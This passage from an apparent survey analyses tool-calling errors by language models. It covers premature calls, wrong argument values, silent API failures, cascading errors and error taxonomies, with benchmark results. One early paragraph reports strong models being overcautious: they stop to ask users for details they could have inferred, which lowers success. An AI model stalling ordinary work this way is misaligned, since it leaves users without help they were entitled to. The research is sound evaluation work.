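Sometimes the value doesn't exist. In another set of tasks, the user asked for a reply to someone who had never written. The original Qwen3-4B handled 74.5% of these correctly, but after training on ordinary office tasks it handled only 19.1%. Adding training tasks whose only correct answer was to decline raised this to 57.5%, but didn't make the model more likely to ask for clarification when a name was ambiguous.

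Yang and colleagues found that some strong models have the opposite problem and are too cautious. When users left out details, the average success rate of five leading proprietary models fell from 42.9% to 23.5%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to models stopping to wait for clarification when they could have worked out the answer from the conversation. They checked that every argument could be inferred from the current or earlier messages, so models often didn't need to ask the user.

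A model that always asked the user for missing values would do better on the ambiguous contacts and worse on the tasks by Yang and colleagues. A model should first look for the value in the conversation, then consider whether a function can supply it, and ask the user only if neither works. Some training data now includes cases where the model should ask. Tian and colleagues remove a few values from a user's message, have the assistant ask for them, and supply them in the next turn.

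### Why models use values they don't have

The model may plan poorly, failing to work out which calls have to come first. GPT-5's attempt without `func_rgy` and `func_sqo` fits this explanation, as do the skipped lookups that Yang and colleagues found. Success also falls as chains get longer in both NESTFUL and FuncBenchGen, which is consistent with poor planning, but longer chains put more demands on memory too.

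The model may plan correctly but forget which values it has obtained. Maekawa and colleagues favour this explanation, although they define Value Not Yet Known as an error in the sequence of calls and reserve the term "state-tracking errors" for Incorrect Value. Success rates rose for most models when they restated the known values after each call, which supports their view. But a list of known values also shows which ones are missing, so it could help a model plan.

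The model may fill an argument because the format expects one, instead of stopping when it has no suitable value. The ambiguous contacts are good evidence that small models do this. FuncBenchGen's errors can't be failures to ask the user, who has already given every initial input, but the same tendency could still contribute to them where an enforced schema makes the model supply an integer.

FuncBenchGen adds a fourth possibility, that the model misreads the schemas. It may match an output to the wrong parameter because two nonsense type names look alike. The model would then treat the wrong value as correct, and the executor would record Value Not Yet Known because the correct source had never run.

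Tian and colleagues suggest that training data causes many of these errors. In two public training sets, they found that few arguments depended on earlier turns and that values were seldom carried far. Models trained on such data get little practice in tracking values or planning long chains, so this finding doesn't favour either explanation.

Changing one part of the task at a time would help to separate the causes:

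| Change to FuncBenchGen | Cause it would point to if errors fell |
|---|---|
| Tell the model which function supplies each parameter, but not the order of the calls. | misread schemas |
| Also give the model the correct order of the calls. | poor planning, if errors fell further |
| Restate the known values without any help on order. | losing track, although the list may also help with planning |
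| Let the model mark an argument as "not yet known" instead of supplying a number. | reluctance to stop |

Maekawa and colleagues have tested only the restated values. Their traces could provide more evidence without any new runs. For each premature call, a program could check whether the model called the missing function later. If it did, the call was merely early, and if it never did, the model probably failed to identify the function as necessary. The program could also search the earlier part of the trace for the number the model used. A number that doesn't appear there is probably invented, while one that matches another function's output suggests a mix-up. With 900 possible values, few of those matches would be coincidences.

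## Known variables with incorrect values

In an incorrect-value error, the right value is available to the model, but the call uses a different one.

### Forms of the error

| Form | Example | Can FuncBenchGen produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | The model searches for tours near the restaurant instead of the hotel. | yes |
| Stale value | The user switches to another hotel, but the model still uses the first hotel's identifier. | only after a faulty call |
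| Copying slip | The model writes `loc_4871` for `loc_4817`. | yes |
| Wrong format or unit | The model writes `12/05/2027` where the function needs `2027-05-12`, or gives a price in dollars instead of euros. | no |
| Misread request | The user wants a taxi an hour after the tour, and the model books one for an hour before. | no |

Each variable in FuncBenchGen has one correct value for the whole task, so correct values can't go out of date, but a model can still reuse a wrong value after obtaining the right one. In the earlier task with four functions, a model might incorrectly call `func_tov(mibe=572)` and get 406, repeat the call correctly and get 190, and then pass the old 406 to `func_ruz`. Format and unit errors can't occur because every value is a plain integer. The prompt lists the initial inputs by name and asks for one variable, so there is almost nothing to misread.

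Xiong and colleagues separate format errors from other wrong values. This distinction is useful because a model that gets only the format wrong has still interpreted the request correctly.

Sometimes the request causes the misreading. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) translates a benchmark of simulated assistant tasks from English into ten languages. In one task, the user says "Delete my contact from the US", but the address book contains two American contacts. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 detected the mismatch and asked which one the user meant. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, the phrase can mean one contact or several, and the model deleted both. The linguists who examined the case attributed the error to the translation rather than the model.

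### GPT-5's ninth call

Maekawa and colleagues print an attempt in which GPT-5 took a value from the wrong variable. The task had ten required functions, a depth of 5 and ten connected distractors. These are the calls that matter:

| Call | Function | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | `func_hoj`, required | The call succeeded, so GPT-5 had its output. |
| 7 and 8 | `func_pbb` and `func_ped`, distractors | GPT-5 called two functions that it didn't need. |
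| 9 | `func_nss`, required | GPT-5 passed the correct outputs of `func_puf` and `func_eni`, but used the output of `func_pbb` where it needed that of `func_hoj`. |

The ninth call passes the first three checks because `func_nss` is on the list, the number of arguments is right, and the model has already obtained every value the function needs. It fails the value check because one argument is wrong. All three rules for separating unknown from incorrect values give the same result here, since the true output of `func_hoj` was known and the number GPT-5 used also appeared in the log.

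The trace doesn't show why GPT-5 chose that number. The model had received the output of `func_pbb` more recently than that of `func_hoj`, which may have made the `func_pbb` output easier to pick by mistake. GPT-5 may also have confused the type names in the two descriptions. The schemas contained enough information to choose correctly because no two variables share a subtype.

If GPT-5 had never called `func_hoj`, the executor would have recorded the same mix-up as Value Not Yet Known.

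### Why wrong values are hard to detect

To recognise a wrong value, a program usually needs to know the right one, because the function may give no sign of trouble.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, tested how commercial APIs respond to slightly wrong values. They sent four searches to a database of people and companies. The API expects `vp` for vice presidents and a comma in the range of company sizes:

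| `seniority` | `employees_range` | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

All four calls reported success. The second result suggests that companies of this size have no vice presidents. The third is more misleading because the API ignored the badly formatted range and returned people from companies of every size.

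Across 27 vendors, whether an incorrect value produced an error depended on where the developer had written the rule for that value. All 111 requests that broke a rule in the schema produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule found only in the description failed silently. Monid, a service that gives access to many APIs, caught 110 of the 111 schema violations with its own validator before they reached a vendor. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, and their sample covers only cheap, read-only functions available through it.

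Li and colleagues also gave twelve models a search with a `department` parameter. Its description gave one example, `executive`, although the API accepted at least 17 other terms. None of the 88 attempts used an accepted value for the department in question. These aren't strictly incorrect-value errors, because the models had no way to look up the right term, but they look the same in a log. When the models could see the results and try again, 94 runs ended with no results. Of those 94 runs, the model had tried another value in 11 and told the user that there were no matching people in 41%.

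*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how often agents notice bad tool results. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well agents detected wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. The tools produced the wrong values in this experiment, but a model that passes a wrong argument faces a similar situation when it gets a plausible result.

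Some checks work without a reference value. *StateMirror* compares a call with the live environment, so it can detect a line number beyond the end of a file. In one example, an agent added an extra `100` to a file search, and the tool would have read it as a file name. The detector caught the mistake because no such file existed, but it would have missed the name of an unsuitable file that did exist.

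*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests a value by changing it and checking whether the result changes. If a tour search returns the same tours for two different dates, the API may have ignored the date. This test does not show whether the value was the one the user wanted.

A wrong value can produce a correct-looking result that such a test would accept. When Li and colleagues asked models for certified pre-owned cars, the `condition` parameter was described only as "used or new". The API also accepted an undocumented value, `cpo`, for certified cars. All 23 calls set `condition` to `used` and returned ordinary used cars. An evaluator would have to compare the results with the request to find the error.

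Software between the model and the tool can also introduce a wrong value. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that, of 426 shell calls that failed with a parse error, 306 had been valid until such software changed them. The agent then received an error message about its own text. Other altered calls ran without an error but did the wrong thing. An executor that attributes errors to the model therefore needs to log both what the model wrote and what the function received.

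### Four tests of equality

Even with a reference value, an evaluator has to decide what counts as equal. FuncBenchGen only compares integers. Ordinary values require a choice among tests that make different mistakes:

| Test | A value passes if | Example the test gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | it is identical to the reference | It rejects `NY` because the reference is `New York`. |
| List of accepted values | it appears on a list written in advance | It rejects `cpo` because the list's author relied on the documentation. |
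| Final state | the simulated system ends up as it should | It misses a search near the wrong hotel if the model later books the right tour. |
| Semantic judgement | a person or model decides that it means the same | It rejects the correct name `Dupont` as misspelt. |

Exact matching gives the same result every time and needs no judge. It works best when each parameter has only one reasonable value, and evaluators can design tasks that way. Zhong and colleagues had annotators remove results that would have made several answers valid. For example, if a search for New York returned separate identifiers for downtown and the airport, the annotators kept only one.

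A list of accepted values covers only the variants its author thought of. It can also let wrong calls pass if each parameter has its own list. Suppose a user wants restaurants within 2 miles, and the evaluator accepts `2` or `3.2` as the distance and `miles` or `km` as the unit. A call with `2` and `km` passes, although it searches a much smaller area. To prevent this, the evaluator has to list valid combinations of values.

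Comparing final states ignores differences that have no lasting effect. In an example from *OmnilingualGAIA2*, a model had to save 13 apartments and did so correctly, but it made 14 save calls, one of them a harmless duplicate. The benchmark failed the attempt because it also compares the number of calls, whereas a final-state test would have passed it. However, a final-state test is poor at classifying individual calls, because a search with a wrong value changes nothing in the system and so goes undetected.

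Zhong and colleagues also compare the responses to individual calls. If a hotel search assumes one adult by default, a call with `adults=1` and a call without it return the same hotels and count as equal. This works only if requests with different meanings produce different responses. In the people search above, `51-200` and no range gave the same count, so comparing the counts would have hidden the faulty value.

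Semantic judgement can accept `NY` for `New York` without a list. Zhong and colleagues use GPT-4o for this when the stricter tests fail. The rejected `Dupont` comes from *OmnilingualGAIA2*, where the model had written the name correctly but the judge reported it as "Dupon". In another task, the judge rejected a price without a currency in two runs and accepted the same omission in a third. Despite such mistakes, on the English attempts that needed its judgement, its agreement with human labels was at least 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A single wrong verdict can still add an error to a trace that has none.

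*UniACE* (2026) uses a language model to apply strict rules modelled on the Berkeley leaderboard, including exact spelling of parameter names. This is less consistent than using a rule-based checker.

*UniToolCall* (2026) uses a form of semantic matching that needs less computation. If a call fails an exact comparison, the program calculates ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Shared words are a weak guide to meaning. "Meet Anna at the north entrance at 17:00" and the same message with "south" share seven of eight words and score 0.875, but the recipient would go to the wrong entrance. `NY` and `New York` share no words and score zero, although they mean the same thing.

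### Right meaning, wrong language

The choice of test matters especially when the user and the function use different languages. In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) translated requests from the Berkeley tests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but left the functions in English. If a user asks in Chinese about the weather in New York, for example, the model might call the right function but copy the city's Chinese name from the request, while the reference answer is `New York`.

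Thirteen models received the original English requests, fully translated requests, and partly translated requests that kept the expected values in English. Full translation clearly increased errors, mainly because the models gave values in the wrong language. Most of these values had the right meaning. Partial translation removed many of the errors, and some models, including GPT-5, then sometimes did as well as they had in English. This is good evidence that they had understood the requests.

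Values in the wrong language were most common in Chinese, less common in Hindi and rare in Igbo, where models more often misunderstood the request.

Luo and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the model to write values in English, translating the request before the call, and translating the values afterwards. All three reduced wrong-language values in Chinese and Hindi, but none raised performance to the English level. Telling the model to use English worked inconsistently. Translation often produced a synonym of the expected value, which exact-match scoring then rejected. In Igbo, the remedies helped little and sometimes increased errors.

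Luo and colleagues describe calls with wrong-language values as "non-executable", but they didn't run them. They compared each call with an English reference and assumed that the function would accept nothing else. Many functions do require an English term or code, but a map service might well recognise a city's Chinese name. Errors also rose substantially when the researchers paraphrased the English requests, because the models' wording no longer matched the reference. The study shows that models copy the user's language into arguments, but not how many of those calls would fail in practice.

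A model can also make the opposite mistake and translate a value that should stay in the user's language. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) assumes that values from the user should stay in that language unless the API specifies another. If someone dictates a Hindi message to a friend, the message value should stay in Hindi, even if the function also needs an English code for the delivery method. The right language depends on the parameter, so using one language for the whole call will sometimes be wrong.

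### Values as the main argument problem

*Agent Seer* reports 223 argument failures involving values and only 11 involving parameter names, all in written test scenarios rather than in calls made by working agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the 337 scenarios from the specifications of seven sets of tools, including Git, Redis and Slack. Each scenario contains a user's request and the calls an agent should make, with arguments, but no tools were run.

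A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the calls without a reference answer. It scored arguments on completeness, names, values, types, format and relevance. Of 391 evaluation records, 42% had fully correct arguments.

The published counts are not fully consistent. The failures in the six categories add up to 360, although the 42% figure leaves only about 227 records with imperfect arguments. According to the paper, each record counts once, under its lowest score, but some must appear in several categories, perhaps because of ties.

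The scoring rules could also inflate the count for values, because a wrong name or a missing required argument sets the value score to zero too. In a looser count of every score below the maximum, 240 records lost marks for values, 16 for names and 23 for completeness, so wrong names and missing arguments can explain at most 39 of the 240. A judge from another model family, Qwen3.5, produced a similar result, with 252 records losing marks for values and 21 for names. However, both judges could make the same mistakes, and no people checked the scores.

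Git had the lowest argument score. Its tools have 11.2 parameters on average, nearly all of them optional, and seven tools have a parameter called `ref`. This parameter sets the commit to start from in `log`, the version to compare against in `diff`, and the object to display in `show`. A model can easily fill `ref` with a valid reference that is wrong for the parameter's role in that tool.

Some of these failures may belong in FuncBenchGen's other main class, Value Not Yet Known. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the calls in each scenario before the program generated any results. If a later call needed an identifier from an earlier one, the model had to invent it or leave a placeholder. FuncBenchGen would record that as Value Not Yet Known, but *Agent Seer* has no separate category for values that don't exist yet.

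## How often each error occurs and how to count it

Maekawa and colleagues ran FuncBenchGen on seven models from 2025, which newer models have all since replaced. They varied the number of required functions (5, 10 or 20), the depth of the dependencies, the number of distractors (0, 10, 20 or 40), and whether all, half or none of the distractors were connected. They generated five random graphs for each combination. A model could make at most twice the minimum number of calls.

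### Success rates

| Model | 5 required functions | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Maekawa and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better than general-purpose ones. They count Qwen3 as a reasoning model, but the release they list, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, has no thinking mode. That may be why it did no better than GPT-4.1 on the shortest tasks.

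With ten required functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of tasks at depth 1 but fewer than 30% at depths 4 to 8. At depth 1, nine of the functions need only values from the prompt, so a model can call all nine in its first round and the target function in its second. At depth 9, every function after the first needs the output of the one before it, so the model has to get ten successive rounds right.

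GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3 did slightly better at depths 8 and 9 than at depths 5 to 7. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that a nearly straight chain leaves fewer choices at each step. But each model made only 50 attempts per depth, so the small rise could be due to chance. In a separate test with 40 required functions, GPT-5 solved nothing at depth 9 or beyond.

Connected distractors lowered success more than disconnected ones for most models. With an even mixture of the two, success rates were usually between those with no distractors and those with only connected ones. Disconnected distractors had less consistent effects. Gemini-2.5-Pro did worse with them than with no distractors, while GPT-5 did better. Maekawa and colleagues speculate that the extra functions prompted GPT-5 to consider its calls more carefully.

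With ten required functions, GPT-5 solved 13 of 45 tasks (28.9%) without distractors and 159 of 405 (39.3%) with distractors of all kinds. Because so few tasks had no distractors, this gap could be due to chance. The harm from distractors is clearer on GPT-5's minimal thinking setting, where it solved more than half of the five-function tasks without distractors but fewer than 20% in every condition that included them.

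### Which errors the models made

This is the full breakdown of faulty calls:

| Model | Function Not Found | Wrong Number of Inputs | Value Not Yet Known | Incorrect Value | Total faulty calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 20.4% | 6,054 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 13,180 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.4% | 0.2% | 69.1% | 28.3% | 5,756 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.0% | 0.9% | 81.3% | 17.9% | 235 |
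| Qwen3 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 25.8% | 9,472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.2% | 26.8% | 3,597 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 8,560 |

Unknown variables are the most common error for every model, followed by incorrect values. Gemini-2.5-Pro is the only model with a noticeable share of calls to non-existent functions, about 138. Wrong argument counts are almost absent, although strict mode may have prevented some of them.

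Each percentage is a share of one model's faulty calls, so a high percentage doesn't mean the model makes that error often. Gemini-2.5-Flash has the highest share of unknown-variable errors but the fewest such errors, about 191. GPT-5-mini, which ties for the lowest share, made about 8,800. It also made about 4,400 incorrect-value errors, roughly a hundred times as many as Gemini-2.5-Flash's 42.

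The breakdown also reflects long tasks more than short ones, because long tasks involve more calls. Tasks with 20 required functions made up 43% of GPT-5's attempts but about 71% of the calls in its failed attempts. Short tasks could have a different mix of errors without changing the totals much.

### Failures without a faulty call

A task can fail without a faulty call, because the model can stop too soon. The published figures show that Gemini-2.5-Flash usually failed in a similar way.

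The first step is to work out how many tasks each model attempted. There are ten distractor settings: one with none, and three quantities in each of three connection types. Maekawa and colleagues tested four depths for five required functions, nine for ten and ten for twenty. With five graphs each, that gives 200, 450 and 500 attempts, or 1,150 in total. The success rates fit these numbers. For example, GPT-5's 38.2% is 172 of 450, and every rate for the twenty-function tasks is a whole number of attempts out of 500. (One caption gives the distractor quantities as 0, 5, 10 and 20, which doesn't change the total.)

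Gemini-2.5-Flash therefore solved 63, 62 and 36 tasks at the three sizes and failed the other 989, but it made only 235 faulty calls. Even if each faulty call occurred in a different failed attempt, 754 failures (76%) would contain none. The real number is probably higher, because some attempts likely had several faulty calls. This calculation assumes that the error counts cover the same 1,150 attempts, as their caption suggests.

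With distractors, Flash averaged 1.1 to 1.3 calls per failed attempt, too few to finish even a five-function task. Without distractors, the averages were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.0 calls for the three task sizes. On the 50 twenty-function tasks without distractors, Flash made exactly 20 calls in each of its five successes and almost none in its 45 failures.

Maekawa and colleagues suggest that Flash gave up when it couldn't find the correct path. In the attempts with no calls, Flash hadn't tried any path, but it may have judged the task impossible from the schemas alone. These numbers could also arise if the program treated an empty or malformed reply as a final answer, and the published results don't rule this out.

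The average number of calls per attempt also gives a rough estimate of how many of each model's calls were faulty:

| Model | Failed attempts out of 1,150 | Estimated calls in all attempts | Faulty share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 758 | 18,500 | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,063 | 19,400 | 68% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 962 | 19,100 | 30% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 989 | 2,900 | 8% |
| Qwen3 | 1,072 | 15,900 | 59% |
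| GPT-4.1 | 1,115 | 10,100 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,128 | 14,500 | 59% |

Flash was the most accurate model by this measure, but it failed 86% of its tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had similar shares of faulty calls, yet GPT-5 solved 392 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 35. Stopping early also explains part of this difference. GPT-4.1 averaged 12 calls in its failed attempts at twenty-function tasks, which means many of those attempts ended before it could have reached the target.

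For the other six models, faulty calls outnumber failed attempts, so the same subtraction gives no minimum. Some of their failures may also contain no faulty call, for instance if a model reported a distractor's output as its answer.

### How one mistake becomes several

If a model believes the random number that a faulty call returns, later calls inherit the mistake. Suppose the earlier task with four functions had two more required functions. `func_dap` needs the output of `func_ruz`, and `func_gos` needs the output of `func_dap` and computes the target. The model starts with `func_tov`, although it needs the output of `func_kel`:

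1. `func_tov(mibe=314)` returns 883. The model has used the number from the prompt because it doesn't have the right one, 527, yet.
2. `func_kel(wosk=314)` returns 527, which is correct.
3. `func_ruz(hane=527, jolt=883)` returns 271. The second argument should have been 190, the true output of `func_tov`.
4. `func_dap(rilk=271)` returns 459. The argument should have been 645.
5. `func_gos(vemp=459)` returns 902, and the model reports 902 as its answer.

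The model made one mistake and then copied every number faithfully, but the executor counts four faulty calls. Their classes depend on the rule for deciding when a variable is known:

| Rule | Value Not Yet Known | Incorrect Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any result counts | call 1 | calls 3, 4 and 5 |
| Only true results count | calls 1, 3, 4 and 5 | none |
| Search for the number | none | calls 1, 3, 4 and 5 |

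The evidence suggests that any returned value, even a wrong one, makes a variable known. If so, cascades like this one add mostly to Incorrect Value, and the large share of Value Not Yet Known errors needs another explanation, such as models making several premature calls in one attempt. If only correct values make a variable known, cascades could account for much of that share.

Maekawa and colleagues don't report how many errors were inherited, but some of their averages are consistent with cascades. On five-function tasks without distractors, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3 averaged 5.0 calls in both failed and successful attempts. A model that called every function once, got a wrong value along the way and never corrected it would produce this pattern. A model can recover, though, by repeating a call with the right arguments. GPT-5 averaged 21 calls in its successful attempts at twenty-function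 tasks without distractors. Since there were no distractors to call, the extra calls must have been repeats or mistakes that it later corrected.

In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured cascades directly. In their tasks, whether a number is even or odd determines which function the model should call next, so a wrong choice changes everything that follows. They tested each model twice, once with a correct history before every call and once with the model's own history. At a depth of six calls, Llama-3.1-8B got 57.2% of calls right with a correct history and 17.9% with its own.

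Once a model had made an error, none of the 869 later steps matched the reference. Noorain and colleagues show that their scoring rule made any other result nearly impossible. After an error, the model has a number that isn't on the reference path, and it can't work out the right one because the formulas inside the functions are hidden, so it would score zero even if it reasoned perfectly from that point.

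They then rescored the same outputs, accepting a call if it correctly continued from the number the model had, even if that number was wrong. Under this rule, an earlier error reduced accuracy by about 15% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% for ALLaM-2-7B, relative to a history without errors. Many of the later "errors" were therefore correct continuations from a wrong number. The estimates are imprecise, with intervals of 2% to 27% and 7% to 50%. The arguments were also easy to supply, because the model only had to copy a number from the previous turn. Applying the same rule to the FuncBenchGen example would leave one error, the premature call to `func_tov`.

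One error can also cause another in the same call. A model that picks the wrong function will usually supply the wrong arguments too, and a program that checks only the arguments will record the failure as an argument error. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) altered tool names, user requests, tool results or error messages, then used fixed rules to trace each visible error back to the earliest stage that could explain it. When they changed the tool names or descriptions, the traced source differed from the visible error in 35% of failures.

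To test these attributions, the researchers checked whether the task would have succeeded if the blamed stage had been corrected. It would have in 71 of 98 cases, but in none of the 22 with several independent faults. The method is limited in practice because its rules depend on knowing which kind of disturbance the researchers introduced, and a developer reading an ordinary trace doesn't know that.

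### Counting calls, first errors or tasks

Cascades make the choice of what to count important. Take four invented attempts, where U is an unknown-variable error and I an incorrect-value error:

- Attempt 1: U, I, I, I
- Attempt 2: U, I, I
- Attempt 3: U
- Attempt 4: I, I

| What is counted | Unknown variable | Incorrect value |
|---|---|---|
| Every faulty call | 3 | 7 |
| Only the first faulty call in each attempt | 3 | 1 |
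| Attempts with at least one error of the class | 3 | 3 |

Incorrect values are the main problem in the first row, a minor one in the second and level with unknown variables in the third.

The type of error that accounts for the most calls may not affect the most attempts. *StateMirror* includes a study of 4,398 attempts by coding agents, in which two annotators classified 9,595 calls that assumed something false about the environment. Of these, 1,220 broke a tool's schema, and 191 assumed the wrong file was open or gave a line number outside the file. But the schema errors came from only 101 attempts, at an average of about twelve each, while the file and line errors came from 131. A developer who wants to reduce wasted calls would start with the schema errors, while one who wants to help the most users might start with the file and line errors.

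Counting every call is useful for measuring the effects of errors, since each faulty call takes time and may change something. FuncBenchGen's published totals count calls. Counting the attempts that contain each error shows how widespread it is, but the classes then overlap because one attempt can contain several errors. *RecToolBench* (2026), a test of tools for making recommendations, analysed attempts by GPT-5.4. It found dependency failures, which include calls made before their prerequisites, in 54.1% of attempts and failures to find the target item in 53.6%. Some attempts had both, and the dependency failure may well have caused the failure to find the item.

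Counting only the first error in each attempt avoids counting errors that result from earlier ones. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. Its program replays an attempt until it reaches the first call that couldn't validly run, records how far the attempt got, and gives that call one of five labels. As in FuncBenchGen, fixed rules assign the label, and if several labels fit, the program uses the first in a set order. The program can miss wrong values because it only tests whether a call can run. For example, it would accept a tour search near the wrong hotel.

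First-error counts also miss independent mistakes later in the attempt and overrepresent errors that tend to happen early. For example, a model can make a premature call on its first turn, but it can't miscopy a result until it has one. A model can also recover after its first error, so these counts are weak evidence of why tasks fail.

Rezaeian and colleagues found that many attempts succeeded despite an invalid call. In one set-up, GPT-5.4 wrote a plan and then followed it without any check on the plan. It reached the right outcome in 94% of 200 multi-turn Berkeley tasks, but only 47% of its attempts were free of invalid calls, so at least 47% of all attempts must have succeeded despite one. The coding agents in *StateMirror*'s study also recovered from errors. At least one of the confirmed errors appeared in 32.3% of successful attempts and 46.6% of failed ones. An error class that is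 common in failed attempts may be nearly as common in successful ones, so judging whether it matters requires comparing its frequency in both.

The traces from FuncBenchGen would support all three counts. Splitting them by outcome would also show which classes separate failed attempts from successful ones.

### Counts from newer models

Nobody appears to have published FuncBenchGen's error breakdown for models released in 2026. The closest substitute is *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses an escape-room game. Its tasks are also dependency graphs, with 5 to 25 steps, and use unfamiliar combinations of tools such as decoders and file readers. Its results cover sixteen models, including GPT-5, which also appears in FuncBenchGen's results.

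| Model | Solved with 5 steps | Solved with 20 steps | Missing required parameters per task, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 71.0% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 60.0% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 53.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 10.9 |

The newer models did much better than GPT-5, but they still did worse on long tasks than on short ones and still called functions too early. Guo and colleagues measured the share of calls to a dependent function that came before the model had solved all the steps that function relied on. With 5 steps, the rate was below 9% for most models. With 20, it was 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 22.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45.1% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the highest they report.

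These rates are shares of calls to dependent functions, so they aren't comparable with FuncBenchGen's 66.8% to 81.3%, which are shares of faulty calls. The game also shows a model which parameters were wrong after each failed call. A wrong guess therefore does less harm than in FuncBenchGen, where a wrong value returns a plausible number, and some of the premature calls may have been deliberate guesses. Both tests show a trend in the same direction, though, with premature calls becoming more common in longer tasks for every model that Guo and colleagues analysed.

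The most surprising result is that GPT-5 left out a required parameter about once in every eleven calls in the game, after making essentially no argument-count errors in FuncBenchGen. The game's parameters are more varied than FuncBenchGen's integers, and its interface let incomplete calls through and reported the error. Some of these omissions may correspond to FuncBenchGen's unknown variables, with the model leaving a parameter empty instead of inventing a number. On the 20-step tasks, GPT-5 also made fewer calls than any other model except Claude Opus 4.6. Guo and colleagues interpret this as stopping too soon, because GPT-5 solved so few of those tasks.

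Omitted calls still matter for newer models. In *PluginEval*, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of parameter errors among the models tested, but it omitted needed calls and made unneeded ones often enough to lower its overall result. Neither problem would fit into FuncBenchGen's four classes.

The mix of errors depends on the task as much as on the model. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) classified the errors that many models made on tasks that need only one call. Most of the models regularly produced wrong values and wrong types. Unknown variables rarely occur in such tasks because no call depends on an earlier result.

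## Other taxonomies and the people or models that label them

FuncBenchGen's four classes leave out skipped calls and valid but unwanted calls. Several other benchmarks label such mistakes. Some assign the labels by rule, while others rely on people or language models, which makes their counts harder to reproduce.

### Who assigns the label

In *TOOLSCAN*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used mostly rules to sort errors on 150 requests about films, patents, travel and similar subjects into seven types. A program checks each call's format, function name, argument names and argument types before running it. To find missing calls and wrong values, it compares the attempt with human-annotated reference solutions. When a request has several, the program uses the one that gives the fewest errors, so a model isn't penalised for taking a different valid route.

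In *CRITICTOOL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) mostly chose each error's label before creating the error. They took correct attempts from other benchmarks and had GPT-4o add a mistake of a given type to one step, using mistakes they had seen in real models as examples. People then checked the results and kept 18.63%. Four of the five error types are model mistakes, and the fifth covers tool failures, such as timeouts.

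*ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to name and explain each error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet created the examples by inserting mistakes into correct conversations between users and an assistant that could search and book, with 300 examples for each of eight error types.

In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) had human annotators label 100 failed attempts at competition mathematics problems for each model, choosing all that applied from nine error types. A program could have assigned some of these labels, such as invented tool names and exact repeats, but others, such as a bad plan, require someone to read the attempt. Choi and colleagues don't report how closely the annotators agreed.

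### How the labels compare

The first four rows of this table correspond to FuncBenchGen's checks. The next six are mistakes for which FuncBenchGen has no class.

| Mistake | Kokane and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Hamad and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name not on the list (name resolution) | Incorrect Function Name | Tool Hallucination | none | Tool Hallucination |
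| Breach of the schema (schema conformance) | Incorrect Argument Name, Incorrect Argument Type or Invalid Format; a missing argument counts as Incorrect Argument Value | Parameter Key | Required Arguments or Optional Arguments | Formatting Error |
| Value not yet known (dataflow availability) | Incorrect Argument Value | Parameter Value | Premature Invocation | Wrong Parameter Value |
| Wrong value for a known variable (value consistency) | Incorrect Argument Value | Parameter Value | Required Arguments or Optional Arguments | Wrong Parameter Value |
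| Too few calls | Insufficient API Calls | none | three Non-invocation labels | Plan Error, Tool Selection Error or Incomplete Execution |
| Repeated call | Repeated API Calls | none | none | Repeated Call |
| Unsuitable tool | none | Tool Selection | Tool Prediction | Tool Selection Error |
| Call made when none was needed | none | none | none | none |
| Failure of the tool itself | none | Environment | none | none |
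| Misread result | none | none | Observation Reasoning | Thought Error or Observation Omission |
| **Who or what assigns the label** | rules and annotated reference solutions | GPT-4o creates the error to order, and people filter the results | a trained language model | people |
| **Several labels per failure?** | yes | no | no, only the main error | yes |

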